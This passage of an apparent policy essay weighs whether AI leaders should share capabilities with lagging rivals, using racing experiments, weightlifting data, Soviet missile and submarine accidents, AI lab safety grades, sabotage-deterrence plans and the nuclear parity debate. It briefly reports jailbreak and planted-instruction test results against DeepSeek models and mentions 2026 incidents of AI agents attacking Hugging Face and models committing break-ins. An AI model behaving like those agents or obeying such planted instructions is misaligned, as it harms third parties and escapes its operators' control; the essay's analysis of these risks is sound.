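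The models may not have been playing the game as written. Pham and colleagues tested how well one smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story told around the game affected play when P meant safe but not when Q did, although the rules were the same. These results are a good reason not to use language models as stand-ins for AI companies in studies of racing, and they add almost nothing to what the human experiment shows about competitors who are behind.

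### Contestants who trail in sport and war

Sport offers higher stakes and far more data. In a weightlifting competition, each athlete has six attempts and publicly announces the weight before each one. A heavier lift scores more but is more likely to fail, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete intends to take, whether or not the lift succeeds. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes who competed at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

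Athletes who were behind took more risk, unless they were far behind. Moving from first place to sixth added 1.8 kg to the announced weight, about half the average increase between attempts. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking, and athletes below 17th place took no more risk than the leader. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to the chance of catching up, which falls steadily with rank. Liu's model and Roussel and colleagues' formula would predict much the same pattern. The pattern supports the worry about sharing just enough technology to bring a distant rival back into contention.

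An athlete in sixth place was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight than the same athlete in first place, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of leading. A comparison of leaders and laggards should therefore include the extra mistakes a leader may make when rivals are close behind, as well as the risks a laggard chooses to take.

Results vary by sport. PGA Tour golfers between 2003 and 2012 adjusted how much risk they took when they were near the cut, the score needed to stay in the tournament, but responded much less, if at all, to their place on the leaderboard over the closing holes.

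*Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied how more than 5,000 German fighter pilots in the Second World War responded when the armed forces publicly honoured a pilot they had once served with. A working-paper version of the study found that the best pilots then shot down more aircraft and died no more often, while average pilots gained only a few extra victories but died at a significantly higher rate. These pilots were competing for status and weren't losing a race in the usual sense. Still, the difference suggests that the pressure to keep up is most dangerous for competitors who lack the skill to do it, and a leader might be able to share that skill.

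### Two Soviet accidents

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union was behind the United States in most strategic weapons. It had tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, but according to a U.S. Department of Defense account, it trailed in both numbers and capabilities and had only just begun to build a bomber force. Two of its attempts to catch up ended in disaster within nine months of each other.

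On 24 October 1960, the R-16, a new Soviet intercontinental missile developed in response to the American Atlas, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur with some 250 people nearby. The Space Review gives estimates of between 60 and 150 deaths. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the programme, was among the dead, but the Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash. Exhausted workers had taken shortcuts, such as continuing repairs after the missile was fully fuelled, and a wrongly set switch was one of the errors that led to the explosion.

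The Soviet Union built the R-16 because of its race with America, but that race doesn't explain the rush to launch it in autumn 1960. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* draws on a history by Boris Chertok, a leading Soviet rocket designer. According to Chertok, work was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961 when Nedelin brought the deadline forward about eight months, to 7 November 1960, to celebrate the anniversary of the revolution. The article attributes the decision to Nedelin's desire for glory. A commander under less pressure from abroad might have been more patient, but a state that was ahead could have set the same deadline.

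The submarine K-19 is a better example of a competitor rushing to catch up. American submarines carrying Polaris missiles went to sea in 1960, and the Soviet navy had no equivalent until 1970. In the meantime it relied on stopgaps, of which K-19 was one of the first. The navy ordered it in October 1957, and the shipyard rushed it through production and testing. Several workers died during construction, and many naval officers thought the early nuclear boats unfit for combat. In July 1961, while K-19 was in the North Atlantic, a pipe in its reactor's cooling system broke. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so crew members had to improvise one in intensely radioactive compartments. InsideHook's *The USSR’s First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster* reports that seven of the engineering team died within two months and 15 more of the crew within two years. (Despite the title, K-3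 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine, and K-19 was the first to carry ballistic missiles.) The historian Taylor Downing, quoted by InsideHook, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the USSR's First Nuclear Submarine Was a Disaster* both attribute the hasty construction to the wish to catch up.

Haste and inexperience are hard to separate even in the Soviet naval reactor program. Its engineers had little practice building such reactors, and they worked in an industry that punished delay and hid its failures. Some of those conditions would have been dangerous even without a rival. The difference matters for sharing because a leader's technical knowledge could make up for a laggard's inexperience but would not change a deadline set for political reasons.

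Both Soviet cases are also famous because they went wrong. The Soviet Union rushed to build Sputnik 1 to beat the Americans into orbit, and it worked. Countries that were ahead had accidents too. The United States was well ahead in nuclear submarines when it lost USS Thresher, with all 129 people aboard, in April 1963. To show that being behind causes accidents, a historian would have to compare accident rates across many projects on both sides, adjusting for how new each technology was. The two Soviet cases show only that a country trying to catch up can accept terrible risks to its own people.

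### Are trailing AI developers less careful?

At first sight, AI companies fit the pattern well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five companies, most of them further from the frontier, did worse. xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. Two of the five, xAI and Meta, are American, so the split isn't simply between the United States and China.

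Government tests found a similar difference in the models themselves. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a request past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but the gap is too wide to be explained by small choices in test design.

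Labs that are behind may do less safety work for reasons other than their position in the race. Chinese labs have far less computing power than the top American ones, and a company short of chips and staff will probably have less to spend on safety even if it isn't desperate to catch up. The leaders also have a commercial reason to test their models, because they sell to banks and governments, which ask for evidence of testing.

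Regulation affects what companies publish. China requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the results go to the regulator, and the rules mostly cover political and other forbidden content. An index based on published tests and policies will miss much of that work. The two Chinese companies graded in both editions, Zhipu and DeepSeek, rose from an F in July 2025 to a D in December, and some of the rise could reflect better disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so the law now accounts for part of what the American leaders disclose.

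Open release also complicates the comparison. A developer that publishes its weights has less reason to build elaborate safeguards, because users can train them out. Developers that are behind often publish their weights to win users from the leaders, so being behind may weaken safeguards indirectly, through a business decision rather than a greater willingness to take risks. But openness can't fully explain the difference, because the four American models in CAISI's comparison included gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights.

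Companies that have changed places offer a better test than a single ranking, and the results are mixed. When ChatGPT put Google on the defensive, Google said in a company presentation that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI, as Grant (2023) reported in The New York Times. The theory of the reckless laggard would predict this. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in September 2023 when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, three months before OpenAI published a comparable framework. And xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, when the model led several public benchmarks, without a safety report, which it published about six weeks later. The aims of the people in charge seem to explain these three cases at least as well as the companies' positions in the race.

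Companies with weaker safeguards do not necessarily have worse accidents. The gravest known failures of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's models, happened at the two companies with the best grades. More capable agents can do more damage when something goes wrong, and these companies may also look harder for failures and report more of them. A company that is behind, with poor safeguards and a weaker model, may for now be less dangerous than a careful leader. Sharing capabilities with it would remove the protection that its model's weakness provides, unless its safeguards also improved.

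## Might a rival left far behind turn to sabotage or war?

A weak model limits the damage a laggard can do by accident. But a state that falls behind in AI still has hackers and missiles, and it could use them to stop the leader instead of trying to catch up. The argument that it would do so has four steps:

1. The laggard expects the leader's advantage to become permanent, perhaps because the leader's AI is about to start improving itself very quickly.
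2. It sees no way to catch up before that happens.
3. It can still do serious harm to the leader's AI programme.
4. It will be less able to do so later, so acting now looks better than waiting.

The conclusion also depends on enmity, since a laggard that didn't much mind losing would have little reason to fight.

An invented example shows how these premises work together. Let P be the chance that the leader gains lasting dominance if the laggard does nothing, and let e be the laggard's enmity, meaning how bad it considers that outcome on a scale where a disaster is 1. The laggard's expected loss from waiting is P × e. Suppose an attack would halve P but has a 40% chance of starting a war as bad as a disaster. The expected loss from attacking is then 0.4 + 0.6 × (P/2) × e, which is smaller than the loss from waiting when P × e is above about 0.57.

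| Situation | P | e | Cost of waiting | Cost of attacking | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every premise holds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.64 | Attacks |
| Low enmity | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.45 | Waits |
| Slow-moving lead | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.48 | Waits |
| Secure nuclear deterrent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.43 | Waits |

If enmity is low, the laggard expects to lose but can live with it. If the lead grows slowly, the second and fourth steps fail, because the laggard has time to catch up and can still attack later if it doesn't. A secure nuclear deterrent (weapons that would survive a first strike) undermines the first step, because a leader far ahead in AI might still be unable to invade the laggard or dictate to it.

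James Fearon, a political scientist in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI because a disarming strike would be extremely complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. Other analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon's argument seems the better one for AI of roughly human ability, but it is harder to assess for superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything.

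Even if Fearon is right, a government might not believe him. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. In the example, P is the laggard's own estimate, which could be badly wrong.

The risk of nuclear war wouldn't necessarily stop a desperate laggard either. In the first row of the table, the laggard would attack unless the chance of war exceeded 68%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But it suggests that either might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race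 could also make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

### Has any state acted this way over AI?

China doesn't currently appear to accept the argument's premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in July 2026 that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side (80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). He expects them to realise eventually that they can't catch up, and then to want a deal. So a rival that loses hope of catching up might bargain instead of attacking, provided it still has something the leading country wants.

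The clearest coercion over AI so far has come from the leader, the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic calls these controls incredibly successful at holding Chinese labs back. They deny China an input and don't threaten force, though Kokotajlo thinks they have probably made cooperation less likely. Other policies have been more conciliatory. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes the United States as more accepting of commercial cooperation between American and Chinese AI providers, and CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that the two governments have announced the resumption of official talks on AI.

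The case for expecting sabotage or war still relies on analogy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, discusses preventive war but cites no threat of force over AI. It also suggests that there may be none yet because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Covert sabotage is harder to rule out, because a state that had damaged a rival's training run would want to hide it.

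### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking AI dominance. A state has little reason to start such a project if it expects its rivals to wreck it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage, then use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks if it found a threatening project, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. They think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this kind of deterrence already exists among the great powers.

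MAIM would restrain a leader without requiring it to share anything. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only the other. The laggard's ability to do harm, which makes the escalation argument frightening, would then stop the leader from racing ahead.

For this to work, each state must recognise when its rival's project has become intolerable, but states can't count AI capability as they count missiles. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but acting too early means attacking ordinary research. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to supply much of the warning. Spies could plausibly detect a project that needs huge data centres and thousands of staff, but they might find it much harder to learn whether a model has begun to speed up research on its successor.

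Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how vulnerable a well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack, and suggest that better AI surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that governments could prepare for such a crisis by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities. Building them there would save lives in a strike, but it wouldn't help either government predict how the other would respond.

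MAIM also conflicts with the most obvious way to prevent an attack. Mueller lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to make an attack look pointless. A leader that did this successfully would also escape the threat that is supposed to restrain it. A lagging rival that saw the work under way might attack before it was finished.

### A deal backed by the power to destroy

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan that combines sabotage threats with sharing on a very large scale. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

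Under the plan, governments ban runaway intelligence explosions and require frontier developers to publish how they train their models, but model weights stay private. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms, because China and everyone else can use the published methods, though it locks in an advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo argues this would remove much of the motive for war, because countries able to reach the frontier would be less afraid of losing all their power to whoever got there first.

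The two countries would enforce the deal through mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and new Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. As a cruder backup, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where each could seize or destroy the other's without attacking its home territory. These measures are meant to return both countries to roughly their pre-deal computing power if the deal breaks down. If both kept the computing power they had added, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

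*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even a short delay in carrying out the threat could be fatal. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In its scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat might finish before its rival noticed, or copy its model elsewhere before losing its data centres.

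Forethought worries most that the victim of cheating wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction, each side would have only the reserves it had kept out of reach, and China would have just a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Punishing the United States would therefore leave China further behind, and China would do it only if it feared losing control of AI more than losing the race. Kokotajlo argues that the deal becomes more stable each year because both economies have more to lose if it collapses. But having more to lose could also make the victim more reluctant to act.

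*Cooperating against Catastrophe* classifies both MAIM and the AI Futures plan as cooperation that depends on threats of sabotage. In the paper's own model, firms only need to threaten to start racing again. That threat is much easier to believe than a promise to destroy most of one's own computing power.

The plan would also leave China stronger if it failed, because Chinese engineers would still know the algorithms even after the data centres were gone. Forethought thinks this could help China win a later race, but still considers the plan's logic sound because it expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance. Forethought suggests freezing the growth of computing power and advancing software slowly instead, so that less unused computing power is available if the deal fails.

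Getting both governments to agree might be harder still. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would see any deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, and that Washington would probably reject the concessions needed to avoid this. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like the plan only a 5–20% chance of happening, and they put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

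### What sharing does to the motive and the means

Sharing first affects the laggard's belief that it is about to lose permanently. In the invented example, a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 stops wanting to attack once P falls below about 0.63. A transfer that lowers P from 0.9 to 0.6 would therefore remove the motive to attack, but one that lowers it only to 0.8 would not.

As in Stafford and colleagues' model, a small transfer could even create a new danger. Suppose the laggard is so weak that an attack would reduce the leader's chance of dominance by only a tenth. The laggard's expected loss is 0.84 if it attacks and 0.81 if it waits, so it waits. The leader then shares technology that lowers P to 0.8 but also improves the laggard's hacking enough for an attack to halve P. The laggard's expected loss is now 0.72 if it waits and 0.62 if it attacks. It has less reason to fight than before,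 but it attacks because it has a better chance of success.

Sharing tools for monitoring a model would probably add little to a rival's ability to attack, while sharing a model that finds flaws in software could add a great deal. A leader that shares only harmless tools avoids arming a hostile rival, but those tools may do little to convince the rival that it can keep up.

Sharing can also give the leader a motive to attack. A leader that expects the laggard to overtake it faces much the same choice as a laggard that expects to fall hopelessly behind. It can act now or wait until it is weaker. Some Americans argued for preventive war for this reason when the Soviet Union was developing nuclear weapons. The AI Futures plan reduces this temptation by letting the United States keep more computing power than China, but that advantage might also make China reject the deal.

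### Reassurance without technology

A leader could instead try to reassure its rival without making it stronger. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that ordinary arms control suits AI poorly. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. The rival could then see that a new data centre served businesses rather than a weapons programme, without learning how to build the models inside it.

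Sarah Kreps suggests that even a faster race might be safer if it were more transparent, because governments are most likely to miscalculate when they are unsure what their rivals can do. Transparency could reassure a laggard that overestimates the leader's progress, but it would alarm one that discovers it is further behind than it thought.

Reassurance of this kind works better when the laggard fears what the leader is doing now than when it fears how a future government will use a permanent advantage, because inspections can't show what a future government will do. Sharing technology does address this second fear, since the leader can't take the technology back after an election, but that also means the leader can't undo the transfer if the laggard stays hostile.

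Inspections could at least begin before either side gives up technology, provided that each government can account for its own chips. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could prevent this. If China didn't know where all its smuggled chips were, it couldn't prove that it had no secret project, even if it sincerely wanted a deal. He therefore favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them.

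## What does the nuclear debate over parity and superiority show?

In 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1962 it had about eight times as many as the Soviet Union, and by 1972 the two sides' strategic forces were roughly equal, a condition called parity. Strategists still disagree about whether the rivalry was safer under parity or under superiority, when one side had a marked advantage. They argue mostly about deliberate war, but a shared AI disaster might look more like an accident, so nuclear accidents matter here at least as much as the crises.

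### Why extra warheads might not matter

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. It can have this capability with fewer weapons than its rival. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each enemy missile, independently of the others. The attacker then has a 35% chance of destroying every missile if there are 10, and about a one in 38,000 chance if there are 100. Submarines and mobile launchers improve the defender's odds further, because the attacker has to find them first.

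Once retaliation is certain, more warheads add little. In the late 1960s, Robert McNamara's Pentagon estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling that to 800 warheads would raise those figures only to 39% and 77%.

The political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz concluded that the nuclear balance stops mattering once both sides can retaliate. Neither can win a war, so the outcome of a crisis depends on which side cares more about the issue. On this view, parity is stabilizing because neither side fears a disarming strike, so neither has a reason to fire first. But the stability comes from secure retaliation, which a state with a much smaller arsenal could also be capable of. Jervis and Waltz's view was the dominant scholarly position for decades, according to Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and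 the initiation of nuclear crises*.

### Why they might

Matthew Kroenig of Georgetown University treats a nuclear crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each side raises the shared risk of war until one backs down. In his account, superiority helps because a war would hurt the superior side less. To take invented numbers, suppose that, compared with backing down, each state would gain 10 by winning the dispute and lose 90 in a nuclear war. Each will then accept a risk of war of up to 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. If one state has a larger arsenal and could use it to destroy some of its enemy's weapons before launch, reducing its own loss to 60, it will accept a risk of up to about 14%, so its rival should back down first.

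The same arithmetic also supports Jervis. If the inferior state cares twice as much about the dispute, so that it values winning at 20, it will accept a risk of up to 18% and outlast its superior opponent.

Other critics doubt that second-strike capability is as secure as Jervis and Waltz assumed. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it might destroy all of Russia's long-range forces. If an attacker targets 100 missiles, raising its chance of destroying each one from 90% to 99% raises its chance of destroying them all from one in 38,000 to 37%. Brendan Green, partly in work with Austin Long, documented how hard the United States worked during the Cold War to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. Both superpowers kept looking for an advantage long after they could destroy each other. Neither "was willing to risk falling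 behind", as Lieber and Press put it in a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023). That behaviour is hard to explain if everyone thought extra weapons were useless, though armed services and weapons makers had their own reasons to want more.

### What the crisis data show

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) tested his theory on 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises between 1946 and 2001, counting each pair once from each side for 52 observations. He counted a state as winning if it achieved its basic goals, and treated a compromise or stalemate as a failure. States with the larger arsenal were more likely to win, even after he adjusted for conventional military strength. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later book chapter that uses a dataset of the same size, reports that superior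 states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their goals.

The finding is fragile. In a draft critique, *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) re-ran Kroenig's main analysis. His original p-value, the chance of seeing a link this strong if superiority made no difference, was 0.003. It rose to 0.039 after they corrected a mistake in how his data grouped the observations, and to 0.072 after a further adjustment for the small sample. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, even before they questioned any of his historical judgements.

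Higgins and colleagues questioned several of Kroenig's judgments about which side won a crisis. For example, Kroenig had scored the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969 as a Soviet victory, citing Henry Kissinger's memoirs, though Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. Higgins and colleagues listed possible revisions and simulated datasets in which each had some chance of being right. When that chance was only about 5%, the link between nuclear superiority and victory was no longer statistically significant, even at the 10% level.

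However the cases are coded, the data can hardly separate the effects of nuclear and conventional superiority, because the state with the larger nuclear arsenal also had the stronger conventional forces in all but two of the 52 observations. A link between winning and having a second-strike capability did hold up across most versions of the analysis. Jervis and Waltz would have expected the survivability of weapons to matter more than their number, but Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

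Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann started from threats instead of crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, used a new dataset of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and backed the demand with force. A threat succeeded if the target complied before the challenger had to fight. They found that nuclear states did no better than others. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book they published in 2017, gives these success rates:

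| Outcome | Nuclear states | Non-nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| Threat succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Threat succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% |
| Won concessions in a territorial dispute | 35% | 36% |

The last row comes from a separate set of 348 territorial disputes. The nuclear states' 20% success rate is based on only ten successes. Perkovich notes that three of those are the same event, the withdrawal of Serbian heavy artillery from around Sarajevo, counted once for each of the three nuclear states that made the threat.

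The two studies disagree largely because they count different things. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, reports that roughly 85% of the crises in the database Kroenig drew on contain no coercive threat. That database counts the Congo hostage crisis of 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because American aircraft carried Belgian troops on a rescue that Moscow denounced, though neither superpower had threatened the other. Many such studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a success because the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure because Iraq ignored the ultimatum. The studies also differ in that Kroenig compared superior nuclear states with inferior ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's headline figures compare nuclear states with states that had no nuclear weapons.

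Both sides could be partly right. Kroenig counts successful defence as a victory, and nuclear weapons might help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything. *Threading the Needle* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that nuclear superiority gives a bargaining advantage mainly to states that are targets of coercion and have weak conventional forces, and these states often make nuclear threats only as a last resort.

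Later work hasn't settled the matter. Good Authority's *Why Nuclear Superiority Matters for Compellence* reports that superiority makes coercion easier. Suh, who studied how the nuclear balance affects the start of crises, doubts the case for superiority. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that different crises follow different logics, so results depend on which cases a researcher picks. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* questions whether warhead counts are the right measure, since governments don't always know the true balance.

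*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) is the most useful reanalysis for the question of sharing because it looks at the size of the gap between arsenals. Fanlo and Sukin re-ran the crisis data with definitions of superiority ranging from one extra warhead to fifty times as many. Superiority gave an advantage only when they counted tiny differences, and the advantage disappeared once they required the larger arsenal to be at least twice the size of the smaller. When one side had at least 18 times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred its opponent 82% of the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

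This doesn't show that weakness is an advantage, because a hopelessly outgunned state usually gives in before a crisis begins and so never enters the data. The weak states that do enter crises are those for which backing down would threaten their survival, and they will run almost any risk. Downes and Glaser argue more broadly, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, that when states can back out early, those still in a crisis tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so nobody can predict the outcome from the arsenals. A wide lead could therefore bring a leader many quiet concessions but also a few crises with an opponent that won't yield. Stafford and colleagues' laggard similarly either stays out or gambles, depending on how much it minds losing.

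### The end of the American monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, when the United States had perhaps 170. Some Americans had already argued for using the US monopoly before it ended. In early 1946 General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a realistic America would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for similar remarks. In a private memo in September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his government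 had formally ruled out preventive war.

The United States seriously considered attacking as its lead shrank, but didn't. Moral objections were a major reason, and so were doubts about whether an attack would work. A military study in May 1949 estimated that atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30–40% but wouldn't by themselves make Moscow surrender. The Soviet army, meanwhile, could have overrun much of Western Europe. A leader with a more decisive weapon might have chosen differently. The narrowing gap may also have emboldened the Soviet Union, since some historians count its bomb among the reasons Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

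The risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was low in these years because the United States had few bombs and normally kept their nuclear cores separate, at first in civilian hands. Neither reason had much to do with the Soviet Union. When a B-29 carrying a bomb without its core crashed in California in August 1950, the conventional explosives went off and 19 people died, but a nuclear blast was impossible. This margin of safety shrank as the Soviet threat grew, because a force that might have to take off within minutes needs weapons that are ready to use.

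### Missiles in Cuba

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the United States was behind the Soviet Union in missiles. In October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States was well ahead, and that after a Soviet surprise attack it could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit in a first strike. Seven months later, the Soviet leadership decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

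Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba both to protect it from an American invasion and to narrow the missile gap with the United States quickly. The Soviet Union's R-16 intercontinental missile was only just entering service, but the country had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba, though not from home. The planned deployment would have about doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the American mainland, at a fraction of the cost of building new intercontinental ones. This is probably the best historical example of a laggard taking a major risk with the technology it already has. It fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning only loosely, because they expect openness to calm rivals that are far apart, whereas here the leader advertised a wide gap and the laggard took a greater risk.

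Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war during the crisis had been between one in three and even. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kroenig counts this as a victory for the side with nuclear superiority. But six of Kennedy's advisers wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority hadn't been crucial, and that the decisive military factor was American conventional strength in the Caribbean. This one case can't settle the disagreement, because the United States had both advantages.

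The crisis was also the worst period for accidents that could have started a war. On 27 October 1962, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and the fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles. The same day, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to use the torpedo and a fellow officer talked him out of it. Keeping bombers in the air was also dangerous. In January 1961, one had broken up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. In all these cases, readiness to fight made the accident possible, and the Soviet bid to catch up had raised that readiness to its highest level.

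### Parity and the treaties

The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles and had roughly caught up by about 1970. In May 1972 the two countries signed the first strategic arms agreements. One froze the number of missile launchers, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each side to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. The treaty legally committed each government to staying vulnerable to the other's missiles, as the logic of second-strike capability required.

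The timing supports the view that a laggard won't accept limits until it has nearly caught up. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, but the Soviet Union refused a deal that would have locked in its inferiority. Formal talks on limiting these weapons didn't open until November 1969. Some agreements didn't require parity, though, since the superpowers set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when the United States was still far ahead. The scare of the Cuban missile crisis seems to have been enough to bring about these measures, which didn't change the nuclear balance.

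It is harder to say whether parity reduced the risk of war. The superpowers had no later confrontation as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had a nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war and a tense autumn in 1983. Parity may also give a country that catches up more freedom to use conventional force. The Carnegie Endowment raises the possibility that China would have this freedom against Taiwan if it ever matched the American arsenal, but doubts that more American warheads would help.

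The race also continued. The 1972 agreement capped launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the world's stockpile kept growing, to about 70,000 in 1986. Missiles also became more accurate, which made those in fixed silos vulnerable again and encouraged both sides to plan to launch on warning, before incoming warheads could land. Such plans meant that a false alarm could start a war. Officers recognised two false alarms in time. In November 1979 a training tape made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, and in September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American launches.

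Accidents with the bombs themselves probably became less likely. The United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine alert in 1968 because crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material. In 1971 the superpowers agreed to notify each other of any accident that might set off a nuclear war. But parity contributed little to this improvement, since the flights ended four years before the first arms treaty. If anything, the continued search for an advantage made false alarms more dangerous by leaving less time to check them.

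### How far the analogy with AI goes

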